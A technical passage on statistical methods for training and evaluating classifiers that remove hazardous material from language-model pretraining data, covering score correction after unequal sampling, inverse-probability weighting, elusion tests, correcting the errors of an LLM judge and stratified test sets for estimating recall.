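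This method avoids searching for medical documents or labeling them one at a time, but it depends on the model already having features for the subject. Rathi and Radford warn that small models may not have features varied enough for more realistic and difficult subjects. A narrow kind of weapons knowledge could easily be one of those subjects.

Their experiment with weak labels is more relevant to a developer whose first classifier is poor. They trained a weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter model, on up to half of the training data and used it to label the other half. They then trained the 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels. This larger classifier did better than the weak one on single tokens but consistently worse on whole documents.

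This is evidence against using the first document classifier to label more pages and then training a larger classifier on those labels. It isn't evidence against active learning, where an expert or a strong judge provides the new labels. It also doesn't apply directly to O'Brien and colleagues, whose judge was far larger than the classifier that learned from it. The difference may arise because labeling whole documents produces far fewer labels than labeling tokens, so mistakes have less chance to average out. Rathi and Radford didn't test this explanation.

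### No reported rounds of uncertainty sampling

None of the three teams mentions repeatedly using a classifier to pick uncertain documents for labeling when describing its training data. Only O'Brien and colleagues report using a first-stage filter to choose crawl pages for labeling, and they did it once. After training the classifier, they could have asked Llama to label the flagged pages that scored near the threshold, then retrained the classifier. Scoring the flagged part of the crawl a second time would have added about 0.2% to the compute for the language model.

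Newer work hasn't filled the gap. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine and FineWeb-Edu. They ranked documents with a classifier, removed the highest-scoring 20% by token count, and at regular intervals trained the model to predict text from the top 5% badly. They then measured how much further training on medical text a model needed to match the medical ability of an unfiltered one. Their largest model needed about 20 times as much as a model that had only been filtered.

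The method makes classifier mistakes more damaging. The model learns to get harmless documents wrong if they score very high, and medical documents that the classifier misses stay in ordinary training. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their selection may leave out some parts of medicine. They also used the same classifier to define some of their test sets, which could hide its errors, although they tested on outside medical texts too. They didn't vary the quality of the classifier or the way they chose documents.

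Other recent filters avoid the problem of rare examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removes Wikipedia articles by topic, either biology alone or biology with medicine, chemistry and earth science. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) filters by keywords alone, at three levels of strictness that removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of the records in CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) filters training data for protein models, so it has little bearing on finding web pages.

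The absence of active learning in these filters is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't work for this purpose. Medicine is common in educational text, and dual-use biology made up about 11% of the pages that the blocklist flagged, so a single batch of judge labels yielded thousands of positives. If the definition of hazard covered only one in a hundred of those proxy documents, the same 74,865 labels would yield about 85 positives, with about 65 for training and 10 each for validation and testing.

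## Correcting scores and estimating recall after unequal sampling

Every method of finding positives produces a labeled set in which positives are far more common than in the crawl. Before running the filter, the developer has to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities that are accurate for the crawl and estimate how many positives the filter misses among documents that no search targeted. Both steps require a record of how each labeled document was chosen.

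### Converting a score to the crawl's class mix

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a document is positive are the product of two numbers. One is how much more often its text occurs among positives than among harmless documents, and the other is the odds of drawing a positive from the collection at random. If positives in the training set look like positives in the crawl, and the same holds for harmless documents, only the odds of a random draw change between the two collections. This gives

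log-odds on the crawl = classifier's log-odds − log(training odds / crawl odds)

Suppose a third of the training documents are positive, but only 1% of the documents in the crawl are. The training odds are 1/2 and the crawl odds are 1/99, so their ratio is 49.5, whose natural logarithm is 3.9. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and subtracting 3.9 gives −3.9, a probability of about 2%. A document in the crawl has an even chance of being positive when the classifier's log-odds are 3.9, a score of about 0.98.

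| Classifier's score | Chance of a positive if 1% of the crawl is positive | If 0.1% is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 1.8% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 67% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the documents, so it can't improve a poor classifier, but it helps set a threshold. A developer who will delete up to ten harmless pages to remove one hazardous page should delete any page with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being hazardous. In a crawl where 1% of pages are hazardous, that corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.83.

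Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, compared ways of making this adjustment on images. The best one raised accuracy by 1.1% on pictures collected from the web and by 3.4% on plant species. They warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the developer must first calibrate the scores by adjusting them to match the observed share of positives in labeled data. Calibration matters a lot for rare classes. If a classifier's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be, a score of 0.98 should be 0.875, and a document with that score has a 12% chance of being positive in the crawl instead of 50%.

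Subtracting a constant does not fully correct the scores when the classifier is too simple for the subject. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives the example of an invented disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A model with a single weight for oatmeal cannot represent both effects. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 4 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because people without a family history then count for more. Subtracting a constant moves every score by the same amount and leaves the weight for oatmeal wrong. The word "grafting" could cause the same problem in a simple word-based filter, since it suggests queen rearing on a beekeeping site and fruit trees elsewhere. A fine-tuned language model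 should be less affected because it uses the context of each word.

### Why one constant fails after a keyword search

The subtraction works when the developer picks documents by label alone, for example by taking every tenth positive and every thousandth harmless document. Fithian and Hastie show that when the choice also depends on a document's features, the amount to subtract varies from document to document. It is the logarithm of

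(chance that a positive like this one entered the training set) / (chance that a harmless document like this one did)

Suppose a developer builds a training set from the invented crawl, using 5,000 of the 80,000 positives that contain the keywords and 10,000 random harmless pages. A third of the training set is positive, so the simple formula divides every page's odds by about 500.

| Page | Chance that a positive entered | Chance that a harmless page entered | Correct divisor |
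|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the keywords | 1 in 16 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 625 |
| Does not contain them | 0 | about 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

For pages with the keywords, a correction factor of 500 is close enough. Pages without the keywords have no usable correction. They are never positive in this training set, so a classifier that has learned this perfectly gives them odds of zero. Correcting those odds would mean dividing zero by zero, which cannot recover the 20,000 positives among these pages.

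The constant can also distort scores that need no correction. If the developer trains only on a random sample of the keyword matches, 1.6% of the training set is positive, and the scores are already right for pages with the keywords. The formula would still divide their odds by 16, turning a true 50% into about 6%. O'Brien and colleagues' training set was a third positive overall but only about 11% positive among web pages, so a constant based on the overall share would also have made the scores they compared with their threshold of 0.0105 too low.

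*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a correction for cases where the developer has recorded the variable that drives the difference, such as whether a page contains the keywords. The developer corrects the scores separately for each value of the variable. If half the training pages are positive both with and without the keywords, a score of 0.9 means a 13% chance of being positive for a page with them and a 0.2% chance for a page without them. This method needs training positives both with and without the keywords. It also needs an estimate of how common positives are in each part of the crawl, and that estimate takes a lot of labeling.

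### Giving each document its own weight

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for any kind of selection, as long as the developer knows each document's inclusion probability, the chance that it was picked for labeling. It weights each labeled document by 1 / (inclusion probability), so a page drawn at a rate of 1 in 400 counts as 400 pages, and one drawn at 1 in 9,500 counts as 9,500.

In active learning the probabilities change after every label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for this case. If the pool has *N* documents, the developer will label *M* of them, and the *m*-th pick had probability *q* of being chosen at that moment, its weight is

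1 + ((*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)) × (1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, a document's weight is about 1 / (*Nq*). A document ten times as likely to be picked as under random sampling gets a weight of about 0.1, and one a tenth as likely gets about 10. With random sampling, all the weights are exactly 1.

The weights remove the bias only if every document in the pool could have been picked. If the query strategy never picks some documents, the estimated error is too low by the amount those documents would have contributed. Ordinary uncertainty sampling fails this condition because it always takes the documents with scores closest to 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the strategy's ranking into probabilities and drawing from those, or picking at random with a small probability ε and following the strategy the rest of the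 time.

Picking a document at random with probability ε, and otherwise picking the one the strategy prefers, works badly for a large crawl. With ε = 0.1 and 100 million documents, the preferred document has a 90% chance of being picked next, so its weight is about one hundred-millionth. A randomly picked document gets a weight of about 10. Nine tenths of the labels therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which is no better than one from a small random sample. Spreading the probabilities more evenly avoids this.

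Farquhar and colleagues found that using the weights in training clearly helped linear regression, where a few unusual points can tilt the whole line. But it slightly worsened neural networks with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognize handwritten digits, even though the weights removed the bias they were designed to remove.

Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. Memorizing the training examples makes a network's training error look too low, while active learning makes it look too high by picking unusually hard examples. Removing only the second bias leaves the first uncorrected. Linear regression involved hardly any memorizing, so the bias from picking hard examples was the only one worth removing. On a second image collection, the bias from memorizing was by far the larger.

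A fine-tuned language model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily memorize a few thousand labeled documents, so a developer should probably train without the weights and correct the scores afterwards. This is an extrapolation from results on small networks and images. Farquhar and colleagues, however, expect the weights to matter more when classes are very unequal, which is a reason to use them in training. In testing, the weights usually help and do little harm, because the classifier has not trained on the test documents.

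Weighting each document by the inverse of its sampling rate can change estimated recall substantially. Suppose a test set holds 200 positives from the keyword stratum, sampled at 1 in 400, and two positives from the rest of the crawl, sampled at 1 in 9,500. If the filter catches the 200 and misses the two, unweighted recall is about 99%. Weighted recall is about 81%, because the 200 represent an estimated 80,000 positives in the crawl and the two represent an estimated 19,000.

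| | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting documents | 200 | 2 | 99% |
| Counting weights | 80,000 | 19,000 | 81% |

### Estimating recall from the documents the filter kept

The missed positives in that example come from a sample of documents that the filter did not flag. O'Brien and colleagues did not use such a sample for their recall figure of 98.21%. Lawyers call this check an elusion test. After searching for relevant documents in a legal review, they read a random sample of the discarded ones and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate.

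Suppose a filter works only on pages with the keywords and catches all 80,000 positives there. The developer draws 10,000 of the other 95 million pages at random, and experts label them. The sample should contain about two positives.

1. If the experts find two, the elusion rate is 2 / 10,000. Multiplied by 95 million, that is 19,000 missed positives, and the estimated recall is 80,000 / 99,000, or 81%.
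2. If they find none, the 3/*n* rule says with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 / 10,000. At most 28,500 positives are missing, so recall is at least 80,000 / 108,500, or about 74%.

The developer would find no positives about one time in eight, and a careless developer would then report 100% recall. If the developer finds two, the 95% interval for that count runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so anywhere from 2,300 to 69,000 positives could be missing, and recall could be anything from 54% to 97%. Estimating recall to within five percentage points would take about 190,000 labels, or more than three years of one expert's time at two minutes per page.

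An elusion rate can mislead on its own. In this crawl, even a filter that flags nothing would have a rate of only ten in 10,000, so two in 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds. The developer has to convert the rate into a number of missed documents and compare it with the number caught.

### What goes wrong when a judge labels the sample

A judge could label 190,000 pages in a day, but when positives are this rare, even a small error rate distorts the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false hits and two real ones. Counting all twelve as real gives an estimate of 114,000 missed positives and a recall of 41%.

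A standard correction uses the judge's known error rates. It dates from 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it in this form:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the judge's recall, and specificity is the share of harmless documents that it leaves unflagged. With twelve flags in 10,000 documents, a specificity of 99.9% and perfect sensitivity, the formula correctly gives 0.02%, or two hazardous documents. But the number of false flags varies by chance between about four and sixteen, a range much larger than the two documents being estimated. If the judge flags only eight documents, the formula gives a negative number of hazardous ones. Sipka and colleagues found that such negative estimates were common in practice.

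The error rates are estimated from documents that people have labeled, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in those estimates. In the example, measuring a specificity of 99.88% instead of 99.9% would reduce the estimate to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge separates the two classes poorly, because the denominator is close to zero.

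False flags are easy to correct. An expert can read the twelve flagged pages in under half an hour and discard the ten mistakes. Misses are harder to correct because they are hidden among the 9,988 pages that the judge called harmless. If the judge recognizes only half the positives, finding none in 10,000 pages guarantees a recall of 58%, not 74%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, a judge of conversations with customer-service systems that caught about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the paper calculates, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. If it flags nothing, the true rate can't be bounded without labels from people.

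The developer can measure the judge's recall on known positives, but most of those came from the keyword search, so the result may overstate recall on pages without the keywords, which are the ones at issue here. For example, a judge that recognizes every journal paper may do much worse on forum posts. It is safer to have experts label a few thousand of the pages the judge classified as harmless, concentrating on those most likely to be hazardous.

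### Dividing the labels among score bands

Random sampling treats a train timetable and a near miss alike. The developer can instead have the classifier score the unflagged pages, divide them into bands by score, and sample each band at its own rate. The estimate of missed positives is then the sum over the bands of

(positives found in the band) × (pages in the band / pages labeled in the band)

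Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, derive how to divide the labels. A page's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the average squared prediction error among pages like it. Since the filter treats all the unflagged pages as harmless, the prediction is 0, and the average squared error in a band is simply its share of positives. The number of labels for each band should therefore be proportional to

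(pages in the band) × √(share that are positive)

With 10,000 labels for the 95 million pages, this gives:

| Score band (invented counts) | Pages | Positives | Labels in an even sample | Labels under the rule | Positives the rule should find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 53 | 850 | 17 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 4,500,000 | 6,000 | 474 | 1,970 | 2.6 |
| Below 0.01 | 90,000,000 | 4,000 | 9,473 | 7,180 | 0.3 |

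The sample should now contain about 20 positives instead of two. The standard deviation of the estimated number of missed positives falls from about 13,800 to 8,300, and an even sample would need about 27,000 labels to do as well. The saving in labels is smaller than the tenfold rise in positives suggests. Nearly three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the lowest band, where a single positive would add about 12,500 to the estimate. Most samples would contain no positives from that band, in which case the developer should separately report an upper limit for it, which is about 38,000 positives by the 3/*n* rule.

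Labeling only documents in the top band finds positives quickly and counts the near misses accurately, but it gives no information about documents that the classifier is confidently wrong about, such as those in a missing subgroup.

The rule also requires the share of positives in each band, which the developer doesn't know yet because the sampling is meant to find it. Carlson and Dell suggest substitutes, such as the classifier's own uncertainty or a judge's stated confidence. For rare classes, the developer can also form the bands by embedding distance from a query that describes the topic. Another option is to label a few hundred pages per band first and use the results to divide the remaining labels among the bands. If the guesses are bad, the estimate stays unbiased but becomes less precise.

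### Prediction-powered inference

So far the classifier's scores have only decided where to sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, also use the predictions in the estimate itself. They add up the predictions for every document and then use the labeled sample to correct the total. In the version that Carlson and Dell give for unequal sampling, the estimated number of positives is

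(sum of predictions over all documents) + (sum over labeled documents of (label − prediction) / inclusion probability)

A label is 1 for a positive and 0 for a harmless document. Suppose the classifier gives a forum post in the lowest band a prediction of 0.001, and an expert labels it positive. The post had a 1 in 12,500 chance of selection, so it adds almost 12,500 to the total. A harmless page in the top band with a prediction of 0.3 had a chance of about 1 in 590, so it subtracts about 180. These corrections cancel the classifier's errors on average, however bad the classifier is. Better predictions make the corrections smaller and the interval narrower. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently tested the original method and found that its intervals were valid, while those of an older method were not.

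Carlson and Dell tried this on 2,078 historical newspaper articles, estimating the share that discussed politics. They used a keyword classifier with about 77% accuracy and a fine-tuned model with about 92%. Even with only 5% of the labels, both gave estimates close to the share found by labeling every article, though the keyword classifier gave wider intervals.

The method helps much less with a rare class than with politics, which is common in newspapers. If the labeled documents are a tiny random fraction of the crawl, *n* labels combined with the predictions are worth about *n* / (1 − ρ²) labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels. The hypothetical filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a correlation of only 0.27 on the invented crawl, because most of what it flags is harmless. Its predictions make 10,000 labels worth about 10,800. Cutting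 the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise this to about 17,400.

The guarantee holds only if every document has a known, positive inclusion probability. According to Carlson and Dell, social scientists often break this condition by labeling only documents that contain certain keywords and then drawing conclusions about the whole collection. An expert can also break it accidentally by skipping pages that are hard to judge, because a page's chance of being labeled then depends on its text in a way that nobody recorded.

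Silcock and Löwe point out that a sample meeting this condition is expensive when the class is rare, and they see reducing the classifier's bias as a complement to such corrections. However, the condition allows unequal probabilities, so the developer can oversample likely positives. The lowest band is still expensive to sample, because labeling thousands of its documents may find no positives.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give most of the labels to documents the model is unsure about. They report the same accuracy with far fewer labels on opinion polls, census records and protein data. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide. A filter could easily have this problem. If the classifier scores lecture notes as almost certainly harmless, each might get a one-in-a-million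 chance of selection, and the first one drawn and labeled hazardous would add a million positives to the estimate. Carlson and Dell therefore set a minimum selection probability for every document.

### A test set kept apart from the training loop

A developer can combine these methods in a test set that measures the filter on the crawl as it is:

1. Remove duplicates and unreadable pages by a fixed rule, before any sampling. Then assign a random fifth of the domains to testing and keep every page from them out of the searches, the seed set and the training rounds.
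2. Write down the definition of a positive, and list the subgroups that matter, such as lecture notes and forum posts.
3. Divide the test pages into bands, using keyword matches and the scores of an early classifier. Give every band a sampling rate above zero, including the pages that nobody expects to be hazardous.
4. Draw pages at random within each band and store each page's inclusion probability next to it.
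5. Have experts label every page drawn, without seeing its score. A judge can supply predictions for the estimate, but it shouldn't replace the experts' labels.
6. Run the finished filter on these pages. Recall is the total weight of the positives it flags divided by the total weight of all positives. Precision is the total weight of the positives it flags divided by the total weight of everything it flags.
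7. Report the number of positives found in each band and subgroup, with an upper limit wherever the number is zero. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole domains, since pages from one forum tend to be right or wrong together.

At two minutes per page, one expert would need about 750 hours to label a test set with 12,500 pages from the keyword stratum and 10,000 from the rest. The weights stay valid for a new classifier because they depend only on how the pages were drawn. But a developer who compares ten classifiers on the same pages and keeps the best one will overstate that classifier's recall, so thresholds and design choices need a separate validation sample, drawn the same way from other domains.
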